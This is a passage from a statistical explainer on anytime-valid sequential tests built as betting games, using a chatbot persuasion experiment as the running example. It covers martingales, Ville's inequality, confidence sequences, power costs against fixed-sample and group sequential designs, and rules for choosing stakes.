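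The older remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson showed in 1974 that testing at 1.07 percent instead of 5 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent for ten looks (Gluud and Thorlund 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Other plans keep most of the 5 percent for the final look. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the threshold at 0.0005 percent for the first and 4.17 percent for the last, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. Such rules suit a medical trial whose committee meets on fixed dates. In their basic form, they don't cover a team that looks whenever it likes, or one that sees a promising result and decides to recruit another 2,000 people.

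### A bet against "no effect"

An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α no matter how often researchers check the data or when they stop. One way to build such a test is to imagine someone betting against the hypothesis that the chatbot has no effect. If there is no effect, the bettor is unlikely ever to get rich, so getting rich is evidence of an effect.

The bets are on pairs of people, formed whenever one person from the treatment arm and one from the control arm have finished. For each pair, the researchers subtract the control person's change of opinion from the treated person's. Each change lies between −100 and 100 points, so the difference lies between −200 and 200. Dividing it by 200 gives a number D between −1 and 1. A persuasive effect of 1 point is therefore an average D of 0.005.

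The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each D, the bettor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, and the result multiplies the wealth by 1 + λD. After n pairs:

wealth = (1 + λ₁D₁) × (1 + λ₂D₂) × … × (1 + λₙDₙ)

A positive λ is a bet that the chatbot persuades people, and a negative λ is a bet that it drives them away. With λ = 0, nothing is at stake. In this invented example, the bettor always uses λ = 0.5:

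| Pair | Change with chatbot | Change in control arm | Difference | D | 1 + 0.5D | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +2 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 2 | −4 | +6 | −10 | −0.05 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| 3 | +27 | −3 | 30 | 0.15 | 1.075 | 1.074 |
| 4 | 0 | +8 | −8 | −0.04 | 0.980 | 1.053 |
| 5 | +38 | −2 | 40 | 0.20 | 1.100 | 1.158 |
| 6 | +5 | +15 | −10 | −0.05 | 0.975 | 1.129 |

The average difference is 8.7 points, close to the effect of a typical persuading chatbot, but the bettor's wealth has grown by only 13 percent. If every later set of six pairs gave the same results, the wealth would reach 20 after about 150 pairs.

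### Why the game is fair

Suppose the bettor has wealth W before the next pair. The average wealth after it is

W × (1 + λ × average D)

If the chatbot has no effect on average, random assignment makes the average D zero, and the expression equals W. This holds for every pair, so no sequence of stakes makes the bettor richer or poorer on average. Mathematicians call wealth that behaves this way a martingale. The argument doesn't require normally distributed opinions, a known standard deviation or a large sample.

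The bettor must fix λ before seeing D. A bettor who could choose between λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5 after seeing each result would win every time. Their wealth would grow from 1 to 1.30 over the six pairs above, and it would keep growing even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers who discard a pair because they dislike its result break the same rule. But they may use everything they learned from earlier pairs to choose the next λ.

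The average effect also has to be zero among the people who arrive at each stage. Suppose a chatbot persuades people recruited on weekdays but moves those recruited at weekends the opposite way, and the two effects cancel out. A bettor who notices the pattern can make money by switching the sign of λ. Rejecting the hypothesis would be correct in that the chatbot does affect people, but it wouldn't show that the overall average effect differs from zero.

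Pairing people this way doesn't waste information, because the average difference across pairs equals the difference between the arms' average changes. Sokolova and Sokolov use the same construction for yes-or-no outcomes and note that pairing isn't essential, since a bettor can also update wealth after each person.

A more practical drawback is that D uses change scores, which are noisier than regression-adjusted scores. Researchers can use regression-adjusted scores instead, provided they fit the regression line only to earlier participants. The game stays fair because the line is the same for both arms and doesn't depend on the new results.

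### When to reject

A bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20 by luck. Suppose 10,000 such bettors play against chatbots that have no effect, and each stops on reaching 20. Every bet is fair, so their total wealth is still 10,000 on average after any number of pairs. No bettor can have less than zero, so on average at most 500 of them can hold 20 or more.

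The same reasoning works for any threshold. If a share p of bettors ever reaches 1/α, their money alone contributes at least p/α to the average wealth. This average is 1, so p can't exceed α:

probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis of no effect when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a significance level of 5 percent and 40 for 2.5 percent. The threshold stays the same however many times the data are checked. A rejection stands even if the wealth later falls below the threshold, because the inequality covers the highest wealth the bettor ever reaches.

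The limits on λ keep wealth from becoming negative. A bettor with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and eventually reach almost any target, even in a fair game. At λ = 1 the bettor can't go into debt, but a single pair with D = −1 would permanently reduce wealth to zero, so Sokolova and Sokolov keep λ below 1.

Researchers can divide 1 by the highest wealth so far to get a P value that remains valid each time they check the data. If the highest wealth is 12, the P value is 0.083.

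A study that ends with a wealth of 12 hasn't rejected the hypothesis, but the team can recruit more people and continue betting from 12, even if they do so because the result was encouraging. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, count this optional continuation among the main attractions of such tests.

The real false-alarm rate is often below α because, in practice, some bettors stop with more than 20 and many of the others still have money when the study ends. The rate would be exactly 5 percent only if every successful bettor stopped with exactly 20 and everyone else ended with nothing.

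*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), which applies betting tests to systems that may treat two groups of people differently, includes a way to use this leftover money. If the data run out, the researchers draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if the final wealth exceeds U/α. If the final wealth is 12 and α is 5 percent, they have a 60 percent chance of rejecting. The false-alarm rate is still at most 5 percent, but a conclusion that depends on a random draw would be hard to defend in a published experiment.

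### One side or both

A bettor who uses only positive stakes runs a one-sided test. If the chatbot has no effect or moves people in the opposite direction, the average D is zero or negative and the bettor can't gain on average. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of persuasion in the intended direction.

For a two-sided test, the bettor can split the initial wealth equally between bets on persuasion and bets on a backlash, and reject the null hypothesis when the total reaches 20. In the six-pair example, a bettor who only used λ = −0.5 would end with 0.87. The two-sided bettor would have (1.129 + 0.870)/2, or about 1.00, the same as the initial wealth.

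*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) uses two bettors, each starting with 1 unit of wealth, and rejects the null hypothesis when either reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5 percent level. Each bettor then has a false-alarm rate of at most 2.5 percent. This is nearly the same as rejecting when their combined wealth reaches 40, because one bettor usually has almost nothing left by the time the other reaches 40.

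### An interval that is valid at every look

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has the same problem as an ordinary test. If researchers calculate a new interval at each of ten looks, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one misses the true effect. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95 percent chance that every one contains the true effect.

Researchers can construct an interval that stays valid under continual checking by running a separate game for each possible effect m, expressed on the same scale as D. Each pair multiplies the wealth in that game by 1 + λ(D − m). If m is the true effect, D − m is zero on average and the game is fair. The interval contains every m for which the wealth hasn't yet reached 20. It excludes the true effect only if the wealth in the fair game reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that ever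 happening to 5 percent.

The limits on λ change slightly with m, since wealth still mustn't become negative. A positive stake can be at most 1/(1 + m) instead of 1.

After the six pairs above, a two-sided bettor with stakes of 0.5 and −0.5 can't exclude any effect between −200 and 200 points. If the same six results came up 100 times, giving 600 pairs, the interval would run from 5.7 to 11.6 points. An ordinary confidence interval would be narrower, from 7.1 to 10.3, but it would be valid for only one look at the data. Different stakes (λ) could make the confidence sequence narrower.

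In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) developed this method for data with known limits, such as opinion ratings. They credit Herbert Robbins and his collaborators with deriving confidence sequences in the 1960s and 1970s. The language of betting comes largely from Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, although Ville had already described his mathematics in terms of gambling.

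Abraham Wald developed sequential tests during the Second World War. His best-known test multiplies likelihood ratios, which measure how much better an exact alternative hypothesis predicts the data than an exact null hypothesis. Brannath and Fischer show that this test is also a bet against the null hypothesis, if the bettor stops only to reject it.

### What the guarantee covers

Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2023), in *Sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales*, define a valid sequential test as a stopping rule that has a probability of at most α of ever rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. Under this definition, researchers can check the data on any schedule and stop for any reason. The definition covers only one hypothesis, so a study that runs a separate game for each of 19 chatbots still needs to correct for multiple comparisons, for example by raising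 the threshold in each game from 20 to 380.

The definition also places no requirement on how the test behaves when there is a real effect. A bettor who always chooses λ = 0 never raises a false alarm but also never detects anything, and one who stakes too much can lose nearly everything to noise, even if the chatbot is persuasive. Some strategies guarantee that the test will eventually detect any real effect if the data never run out, but this may take far more people than a study can recruit. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) traces such "tests of power one" to work by Donald Darling and Robbins in 1968.

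Valid stopping rules don't remove the exaggeration in significant results either, because researchers are more likely to stop when chance has made the effect look large. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials with up to ten looks, a correctly adjusted threshold and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimate in the significant trials was 0.53. Stopping a betting test when it succeeds selects lucky results in the same way. Researchers who stop early should therefore report the confidence sequence along with the estimate, since the sequence's guarantee still holds when they stop.

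Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also proved that, for data with known limits, every fair game against a hypothesis about the average has the form used here, with some rule for setting λ. If the bettor starts with 1 and never goes into debt, then only the choice of stakes can change how fast such a test is on the same data.

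## How much power does continual checking cost?

A betting test works best when the bettor already knows the size of the effect. Researchers never do, but power is easy to calculate for this case, and the calculation separates the power lost by checking continually from the power lost by not knowing how much to stake.

### The best case

The researchers again pair each treated person with a control person and bet on the difference between them. δ is the persuasive effect and s is the standard deviation of the differences, both in points. Each difference includes noise from two people, so s² = 2σ², where σ is the residual standard deviation after baseline adjustment.

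It is easier to follow the natural logarithm of wealth than wealth itself, because logarithms add up where wealth multiplies. For a small stake λ, one pair changes log wealth by about λD − λ²D²/2. If D has an average of μ and a standard deviation of d, the average change is about

λμ − λ²d²/2

The first term is the profit from betting in the right direction. The second is the cost of noise, since a bettor who loses 10 percent and then gains 10 percent ends up 1 percent poorer. This cost grows with the square of the stake, so betting more helps only up to a point. The best stake is λ = μ/d², the log-optimal bet, and putting it into the expression gives μ²/(2d²). D is just the difference in points divided by 200, which cancels out:

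average growth of log wealth per pair = δ²/(2s²)

The test rejects when log wealth reaches log(1/α). At this rate of growth, it gets there after an average of

2s² × log(1/α)/δ² pairs

For α = 5 percent, log 20 is 3.00, so the average is 5.99s²/δ² pairs. The one-sided fixed-sample test with 80 percent power needs 24.7σ²/δ² people, or 6.18s²/δ² pairs.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that if the differences are normally distributed, no test that keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and is certain to detect the effect eventually can do better than 5.99 on average. They also show that a test for effects of unknown size needs slightly more, by a factor that grows extremely slowly as the effects approach zero.

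The formula holds only for small effects. The stake λ can't exceed 1, because a larger stake could put the bettor in debt. With σ = 10.5, the value from the American election experiment, the log-optimal stake is about 0.91 for a 1-point effect and 1.8 for a 2-point effect. For effects above about 1.1 points, the bettor therefore has to stake less than the log-optimal amount and needs more pairs than the formula gives. With σ = 18, the same is true above about 3.2 points.

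### The average and the maximum

The average of 5.99s²/δ² pairs is slightly below the fixed sample of 6.18s²/δ², but it applies only to studies that continue until they reject the null hypothesis, however long that takes. Half of these studies finish within 4.5s²/δ² pairs, while one in ten needs more than 11.9s²/δ², almost twice the fixed sample. A study with a limited budget has to stop at some maximum number of pairs, and its power depends on that maximum.

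*Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026), a paper on trials that compare several doses of a drug, reports power for a given maximum sample size. In its strongest scenario, an anytime-valid rule found an effective dose in 19 percent of simulated trials by the time each arm had 100 people, 51 percent by 200 and 95 percent by 500.

For the ideal bettor, a standard formula gives the power at any maximum. After many small bets, log wealth moves almost like Brownian motion, a random path made of tiny, normally distributed steps. Let k = nδ²/s², where n is the maximum number of pairs. The fixed-sample test has 80 percent power at k = 6.18. At the maximum, the ideal bettor's log wealth would have a mean of k/2 and a variance of k if the betting never stopped early. The probability that it has reached b = log(1/α) at some point, known as the first-passage probability,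 is

power = Φ((k/2 − b)/√k) + (1/α) × Φ(−(k/2 + b)/√k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The first term counts paths that end above the threshold. The second counts those that reach it earlier but would have fallen back by the end.

At k = 6.18 the two terms are 0.515 and 0.144, which add up to a power of 66 percent. Raising the power to 80 percent requires k = 8.59, which makes the maximum sample 1.39 times as large as the fixed sample.

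| | Fixed-sample test | Ideal bettor, same maximum | Ideal bettor, larger maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Maximum pairs, as a multiple of s²/δ² | 6.18 | 6.18 | 8.59 |
| Average if the effect is δ | 6.18 | 4.34 | 4.97 |
| Average if there is no effect | 6.18 | 6.09 | 8.41 |

When both tests have 80 percent power, the ideal bettor uses 20 percent fewer pairs than the fixed-sample test if the chatbot persuades. If the chatbot doesn't persuade, the bettor uses 36 percent more, because studies without an effect nearly always run to the maximum. If every chatbot has an effect of either δ or zero, betting saves participants overall only when more than about 65 percent of the chatbots persuade.

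Continual checking loses power because the test doesn't use its full false-alarm allowance. When the ideal bettor has 66 percent power, the false-alarm rate is only 3.3 percent, although the test allows 5. (In this game the false-alarm rate is always α times the power.) The rest of the allowance is accounted for by the wealth left with bettors who never reached 20. A fixed-sample test uses the full 5 percent in its single check.

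Continual checking reduces power by a similar amount in two-sided tests. If the bettor puts half the initial wealth on persuasion, that half has to grow 40-fold, so the average number of pairs needed rises to 7.38s²/δ², compared with 7.85s²/δ² for the two-sided fixed test. If the continually checked test is limited to that fixed sample size, its power is about 67 percent.

### What published comparisons found

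*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares the power of ordinary and sequential tests with 100 observations and a true mean of 0.3 standard deviations. The ordinary one-sided z-test, which compares the mean with its standard error, has 91 percent power. A sequential test that knows the true mean has 79 percent, and one that has to estimate it as the data arrive has 47 percent. In this example, continual checking lowers power by 12 percentage points, and not knowing the effect lowers it by another 32.

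The first-passage formula gives a power of 82 percent for the test that is given the mean. The simulated value is lower mainly because, with only 100 observations, wealth moves in fairly large steps and is checked only after each one. Koning and van Meer also report that using the leftover wealth in a random draw raises the power from 79 to 84 percent.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test developed for experiments at Netflix. The researchers simulated an effect of 0.16 standard deviations with a stricter α of 1 percent. A fixed-sample test needs 2,676 observations to reach 0.95 power, whereas their test, applied once at that sample size, has 0.73 power.

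The 0.73 understates the test's power because it leaves out studies that would have rejected earlier. A rough calculation with a first-passage formula puts the chance of rejecting by observation 2,676 at slightly above 0.8. With no limit on sample size, the test stopped after an average of 1,806 observations, with a median of 1,616. Lindon and colleagues conclude that it needs fewer observations on average and misses fewer effects than the fixed-sample test. That is true if researchers can always continue, but with a firm limit of 2,676 observations they would miss more effects than with the fixed-sample test.

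Sequential tests have a clearer advantage when the true effect is larger than researchers planned for. When it was twice as large, the sequential test by Lindon and colleagues stopped after an average of 515 observations. The fixed-sample test would still have used all 2,676, although just under 700 would have been enough for an effect that large. Adjusting for measurements taken before the treatment also helps a sequential test, and it halved the average sample size in the Netflix data.

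Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes and compared an anytime-valid test with two fixed-sample tests at 80 and 95 percent power. The anytime-valid test needed a larger maximum sample, but its average sample was no larger than the fixed sample and sometimes smaller. This agrees with the ideal case, even though their test had to estimate the effect as data came in.

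*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) reports the least favourable numbers. For an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, the fixed-sample test had a power of 0.90 with 500 observations, compared with 0.44 for a betting test with up to 510. Holmes and Walker write that existing anytime-valid methods often require "a near doubling of the sample size" to match the fixed-sample test.

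Much of this gap comes from which tests were compared. The supplement describes a two-sided betting test that spreads its bets over effects with a standard deviation of 1, almost eight times the true effect. A test that bet on the true effect would have about 80 percent power with the same 510 observations. The 0.90 also appears to be the power of a one-sided test, since a two-sided fixed-sample test would have a power of only 0.83. Doubling the sample is therefore a realistic requirement when the bets are poorly chosen, but continual checking by itself requires raising the maximum sample size by about 40 percent.

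Some papers measure the loss from continual checking differently, which can make it look negligible. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026) calculates how much log wealth a bettor loses by having to do well at every sample size instead of one, and calls the loss "hardly a concern" for practitioners. The paper converts this loss into extra observations, but says the conversion doesn't apply to the sample size needed for a given power.

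### Tracking the ordinary test

Koning and van Meer argue that anytime validity need not reduce power at all. Their method starts from an ordinary test at a planned sample size. After each new observation, researchers calculate the probability, φ, that this test will reject at the end if there is no effect. Tracking φ in this way gives an anytime-valid test.

Suppose the researchers plan M pairs. After n pairs, the differences add up to Sₙ. The one-sided z-test will reject at the end if the total exceeds z₁₋α × s√M, where z₁₋α is 1.645 for α = 5 percent. If there is no effect, the M − n differences still to come add up to a normally distributed number with a mean of zero and a variance of s²(M − n). The probability that the final total crosses the threshold is

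φₙ = Φ((Sₙ/s − z₁₋α√M)/√(M − n))

Koning and van Meer call this the sequential test induced by the z-test. Before any data arrive, the forecast φ is 5 percent, the ordinary test's false-alarm rate α. If there is no effect, the average value of φ after the next pair equals its current value. Dividing φ by α therefore gives a bettor's wealth in a fair game that starts at 1. The maximum wealth is 20, reached only when φ is 1.

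At the last pair, φ becomes 1 if the ordinary test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. Continual checking therefore gives the same decisions as the ordinary test and has the same power.

For a 1-point effect with σ = 10.5, and therefore s = 14.8 points, the one-sided fixed-sample test needs 1,364 pairs for 80 percent power. If the measured effect after half of the pairs is 1 point, φ is 0.29 and wealth is 5.7. If it is 2 points, φ is 0.88. These forecasts are cautious because they assume no effect in the second half of the study.

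The test is of limited use for stopping early. An extreme result from even one missing pair could still reverse the decision, so φ stays below 1 until the last pair is in. In one simulated study by Koning and van Meer, φ was above 0.999 from observation 78 of 100 onwards, but the test could not formally reject until the last observation. Researchers who stop when φ is 0.88 can report that value or reject with a probability of 88 percent, but they can't reject outright.

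The z-test is the most powerful one-sided test at its planned sample size, so any rule that sometimes rejects earlier must have slightly lower power at the end or a larger maximum sample size. The ideal bettor gives up a lot of power. In the example, the bettor can reject halfway through if the measured effect is about 1.5 points, but at the end of the same sample still needs 0.98 points, while the ordinary test needs 0.66. Koning and van Meer show that the log-optimal bettor behaves almost like someone tracking an extremely strict test on a very large sample, which explains why so many of these bettors are still short of 20 when an ordinary study ends.

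### Stopping when the result is nearly certain

Holmes and Walker reject the null hypothesis as soon as φ reaches a threshold γ, such as 0.95, an idea that goes back to a 1982 paper by Gordon Lan, Richard Simon and Max Halperin. To compensate for the early rejections, they track a slightly stricter ordinary test, with a significance level of αγ instead of α. With α = 5 percent and γ = 0.95, that level is 4.75 percent.

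Ville's inequality again limits the false alarms. φ now starts at 4.75 percent, so it must grow to 20 times its starting value to reach 95 percent, and the probability that a fair game ever does this is at most 1/20.

The stricter level raises the final threshold from 1.645 to 1.670 standard errors. If the fixed-sample test has 90 percent power, the new test has about 89.5 percent with the same number of people, and restoring the 90 percent takes about 2 percent more observations. For an original sample of 500, Holmes and Walker give a maximum of 509 observations and an average of 400 when the effect is real. Half of their simulated studies stopped between observations 342 and 467. Holmes and Walker estimate that the new test needs 20 to 25 percent fewer observations on average. For a study planned with 80 percent power, the reduction is closer to 15 percent, because more studies reach the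 maximum.

A lower threshold stops studies earlier but reduces power. With a maximum of 500 observations, lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.1 cut the average number of observations from 384 to 244 and power from about 90 to 82 percent. Holmes and Walker also note that Ville's inequality is slightly too conservative here. In their simulations, a threshold of 0.88 was enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

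They tried the method on the International Stroke Trial, which included 19,397 patients, by replaying the data in the order it arrived. The forecast for aspirin's effect on deaths crossed 0.95 after 7 of the 15 months they analysed. But the trial's final result was already known to be significant, so the example illustrates the method without showing how much time a typical study would save.

### The price of a planned end

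Both methods require researchers to choose a maximum sample before they start. If φ is 0 at the planned end, the bettor has no money left and the test must stop, whereas an ordinary betting test could continue. For this reason, Koning and van Meer don't recommend tests based on the z-test for everyone.

Researchers can still change the plan before the end by treating φ as the significance level for a new test. If the study in the example loses its funding halfway, with a measured effect of 1 point, another team can test new participants at a level of 28.5 percent. At that level, the second team needs only about 440 pairs for 80 percent power to detect a 1-point effect. The overall false-alarm rate remains at most 5 percent because, when there is no effect, the second test's false-alarm rate averages 5 percent across all possible results from the first half.

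Brannath and Fischer point out that medical statisticians already knew this idea as the conditional rejection probability principle. They show that these adaptive trial designs are mathematically equivalent to betting tests. The two differ mainly in purpose. Adaptive designs are meant to use up all of α by the end of the trial, whereas betting tests usually keep some wealth in reserve so that the study can continue.

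The forecasts also require stronger assumptions than the betting test, which requires only ratings with known limits and random assignment. To calculate φ, researchers must know how the final result would vary if there were no effect. With thousands of participants, a normal distribution is a good approximation, but they must still estimate s. Koning and van Meer derive an exact version for normally distributed data with an unknown standard deviation. Holmes and Walker instead use the current estimate and check the false-alarm rate by simulation. In one example, where testing began after 100 of 500 observations, the rate was 4.7 percent.

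### A few planned looks

Group sequential designs, which use stricter thresholds at a few planned looks, fall between the fixed-sample test and the betting test.

The two classic designs divide the allowed false-positive rate differently among the looks. With five equally spaced looks and a one-sided α of 5 percent, Pocock's design rejects the null hypothesis at any look where the estimate is at least 2.12 standard errors above zero. The O'Brien–Fleming design is much stricter at first but requires only 1.75 standard errors at the last look, close to the 1.645 required by an ordinary test.

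The inflation factor is the maximum sample divided by the fixed sample with the same power. At 80 percent power, it is about 1.25 for Pocock's design and 1.04 for O'Brien–Fleming. For two-sided tests, the factors are about 1.23 and 1.03. If the effect is as large as planned, both designs use, on average, about a fifth fewer people than the fixed-sample test. Pocock's design stops more studies at the first two looks but requires a much larger maximum sample.

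Grünwald and colleagues compared their anytime-valid test with versions of both designs that had 20 looks instead of five. The group sequential designs had more power to detect small effects. For larger effects, the anytime-valid test came close to Pocock's design and tended to reject earlier than O'Brien–Fleming. However, the group sequential tests produced false alarms in 7.0 and 6.0 percent of the simulations, compared with 4.4 percent for the anytime-valid test. The excess is modest, and partly uncertain because there were only 800 simulations. Still, it is a reminder that the group sequential thresholds rely on the normal approximation at every look, including the early ones with few participants.

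### Detecting a 1-point effect

With σ = 10.5 and a one-sided α of 5 percent, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Power | Maximum number of people | Average if the effect is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 80% | 2,728 | 2,728 |
| Induced z-test | 80% | 2,728 | 2,728 |
| Holmes and Walker, γ = 0.95 | 80% | 2,782 | About 2,300 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 80% | About 2,840 | About 2,200 |
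| Pocock, five looks | 80% | About 3,410 | About 2,100 |
| Ideal bettor with a maximum | 80% | About 3,790 | About 2,200 |
| Ideal bettor without a maximum | Certain detection eventually | None | About 2,640 |

At $2 per participant, as in the book trial, the ideal bettor with a maximum saves about $1,100 on average when the effect is real. But the team has to budget $2,100 more than for a fixed sample, and it will spend nearly all of that extra money if the chatbot has no effect. The O'Brien–Fleming design saves about as much on average and raises the maximum cost by only about $220.

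For a single planned experiment, the O'Brien–Fleming design or Holmes and Walker's threshold rule is therefore a better choice than a betting test, even one with ideal bets. A betting test is worth its larger maximum sample size when nobody can say in advance how long data collection will last, or when later teams may want to add to the evidence.

A real bettor will also do worse than the one in the table, who stakes the right amount from the first pair. Suppose the bettor chooses the log-optimal stake for a 1-point effect, but the true effect is half a point. The stake is then twice what it should be, the loss from noise cancels the profit, and log wealth doesn't grow on average.

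## Which betting strategy detects small effects soonest?

The log-optimal stake depends on the effect, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. It is μ/d², or

λ* ≈ 200δ/s²

with the effect δ and the standard deviation s of the paired differences in points. (The 200 appears because D is the difference divided by 200.) With the noise of the American election experiment, s is 14.8 points and the best stake for a 1-point effect is 0.91. A real bettor has to guess δ in advance or learn it from the data, and will usually stake too much or too little.

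### The cost of a wrong stake

If the bettor stakes c times the log-optimal amount, then λ = cμ/d², and the growth formula, λμ − λ²d²/2, gives 2c − c² times the best possible growth. Staking half the log-optimal amount therefore slows growth as much as staking one and a half times that amount. A bettor who stakes too little still makes some progress, but one who stakes more than double the log-optimal amount loses money over time.

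| Stake, relative to the best one | Growth, relative to the best | Average pairs without a maximum, as a multiple of s²/δ² | Maximum sample for 80% power, relative to the fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 7.99 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 5.99 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 7.99 | 1.8 |
| 2 | None | No finite average | 5.7 |
| 3 | Negative | No finite average | Never reaches 80% |

*One-sided 5 percent tests. The last column treats log wealth as Brownian motion, as before.*

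At three times the right stake, only 37 percent of bettors ever reach a wealth of 20, even with unlimited data.

Choosing the stake for the smallest effect that matters is therefore safer. If the true effect is larger, the bettor stakes too little but still finishes early. With a stake chosen for a 1-point effect, the test needs an average of about 880 people if the true effect is 2 points, compared with 2,640 if it is 1 point.

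### Rules for setting the stake

With a **fixed bet**, the researchers choose a planned effect δ, take s from an earlier study and keep the stake at 200δ/s² throughout. If they start from a number of pairs, n, instead of an effect, they can adapt a formula by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and stake (200/s) × √(2 log(1/α)/n). For 1,364 pairs, the fixed sample for a 1-point effect, this gives 0.89, almost the same as the 0.91 from the first formula.

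**GRAPA.** The name stands for "growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative". Before each new pair, the bettor works out which constant stake would have earned the most on all earlier pairs, and uses that one. This means finding the λ for which the sum of D/(1 + λD) over the earlier pairs is zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give an approximation that needs no search:

λ = (average D) / (variance of D + (average D)²)

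GRAPA doesn't require a guess about the effect, but its first stakes are based on very little data. In the six-pair example from earlier, D was 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15 in the first three pairs. After one pair, the approximation gives a stake of 20, which is above the maximum, so the bettor stakes the maximum. After two pairs, the average is zero and so is the stake. After three, the approximation gives 5.5, so the bettor stakes the maximum again.

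Waudby-Smith and Ramdas dampen these swings by starting their estimates as if they had already seen one observation with the largest possible variance. Opinion changes vary so little relative to their possible range that this imaginary observation contributes as much variance as about 180 real pairs.

Having to learn the stake from the data makes small effects much harder to detect. Without damping or a limit, a bettor who estimates the stake from n earlier pairs loses, on average, about 1/(2n) of log wealth on the next pair. Over 100 observations these losses add up to about 2.6, nearly the 3.00 needed to reject the null hypothesis. This helps explain why power was only 47 percent in Koning and van Meer's example when the test had to estimate the effect.

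**Online Newton step.** This rule comes from machine learning and adjusts the old stake after each pair:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. After each pair, calculate G = D/(1 + λD).
3. Add 2.22 × G/(1 + the sum of all G² so far) to λ.
4. If λ is now outside the range from −½ to ½, move it back to the nearest end.

The steps shrink as data accumulate. But with s = 14.8, the early steps are typically 0.16, so ten pairs of pure noise can easily push the stake from zero to the limit.

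Thomas Cover devised the **universal portfolio** as an investment strategy. The bettor divides the initial wealth among all constant stakes from −1 to 1, with extra money near the two ends, then lets each part grow or shrink without moving money between them. The stakes that do well end up with most of the money. The bettor's overall stake is the average of the constant stakes, weighted by the wealth each holds.

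A simpler version splits the money equally among a grid of perhaps 20 constant stakes. Its log wealth is never more than log 20, or 3.00, below that of the best stake on the grid. The shortfall is usually much smaller because neighbouring stakes also make money.

Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer one rule over another. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas calculated confidence sequences for 1,000 observations by running 1,000 games, one for each possible mean. The approximation to GRAPA took 0.35 seconds, a grid with 20 positive and 20 negative stakes took 1.4 seconds, online Newton step took 12 seconds and the exact search took 197 seconds. A test of "no effect" needs only one of those games. The grid also has an advantage for confidence sequences, because a suitable version always produces an unbroken interval, which GRAPA doesn't guarantee.

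### Regret and long-run optimality

Regret measures what a bettor loses by having to learn. It is the log wealth of the best constant stake, chosen in hindsight, minus the bettor's own log wealth. The universal portfolio's regret after n pairs is never more than

½ log(n + 1) + log 2

whatever the data look like. After 1,364 pairs, this limit is 4.3.

Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) prove in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* that if a strategy's regret grows more slowly than the number of observations, its log wealth eventually grows as fast as that of a bettor who knew the log-optimal stake from the start. No other strategy for the same game can make wealth grow faster in the long run.

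They prove a similar result for the time to rejection. If ℓ is the best average growth per pair, every strategy needs at least log(1/α)/ℓ pairs on average to reject. Under a mild condition on the data, the ratio of a low-regret strategy's average to this minimum approaches 1 as α approaches zero. For small persuasive effects, ℓ is δ²/(2s²), so the minimum is 5.99s²/δ² pairs at the 5 percent level.

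Online Newton step doesn't qualify because it can't stake more than ½. For a 1-point effect with s = 14.8, the best stake is 0.91, and staking ½ gives only 80 percent of the best growth rate, however long the study runs.

The theorem doesn't show which strategy is best for an ordinary experiment, because regret becomes unimportant only when it is small compared with log(1/α). At the 5 percent level, log(1/α) is 3.00, less than the universal portfolio's regret limit of 4.3. For a 1-point effect and an α of one in a million, the regret limit would still add about 38 percent to the growth a bettor needs. That addition falls to 10 percent only when α is around 10⁻²⁵.

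The actual regret is usually much smaller than the limit. In a typical study of 1,364 pairs with a true effect of 1 point, the universal portfolio would end about 1.1 behind the best constant stake, mostly because it bets in both directions. The regret is small because the differences between people are small compared with the 200 points allowed for, so many stakes earn nearly the same.

Other guarantees are even further from actual performance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues quote a limit from *Auditing Fairness by Betting* on the average time to rejection for online Newton step. For a 1-point effect at the 5 percent level, the limit is about 60 million pairs, while the ideal bettor needs about 1,320. The guarantee has to hold for the noisiest possible data, so it is no use for planning a sample size.

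### Spreading the money over possible effects

A bettor can also use a mixture, which spreads the initial wealth over possible effect sizes. Past experiments can help the bettor choose the mixture.

Let S be the sum of the differences after n pairs. A bettor who stakes the log-optimal amount for an effect of θ points then has a wealth of about

exp(θS/s² − nθ²/(2s²))

Suppose the bettor spreads the money over all values of θ according to a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ points. Averaging the wealth over this distribution gives

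wealth = exp(½z² × g/(1 + g)) / √(1 + g)

where z = S/(s√n) is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and g = nτ²/s². Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for z gives the boundary for rejection:

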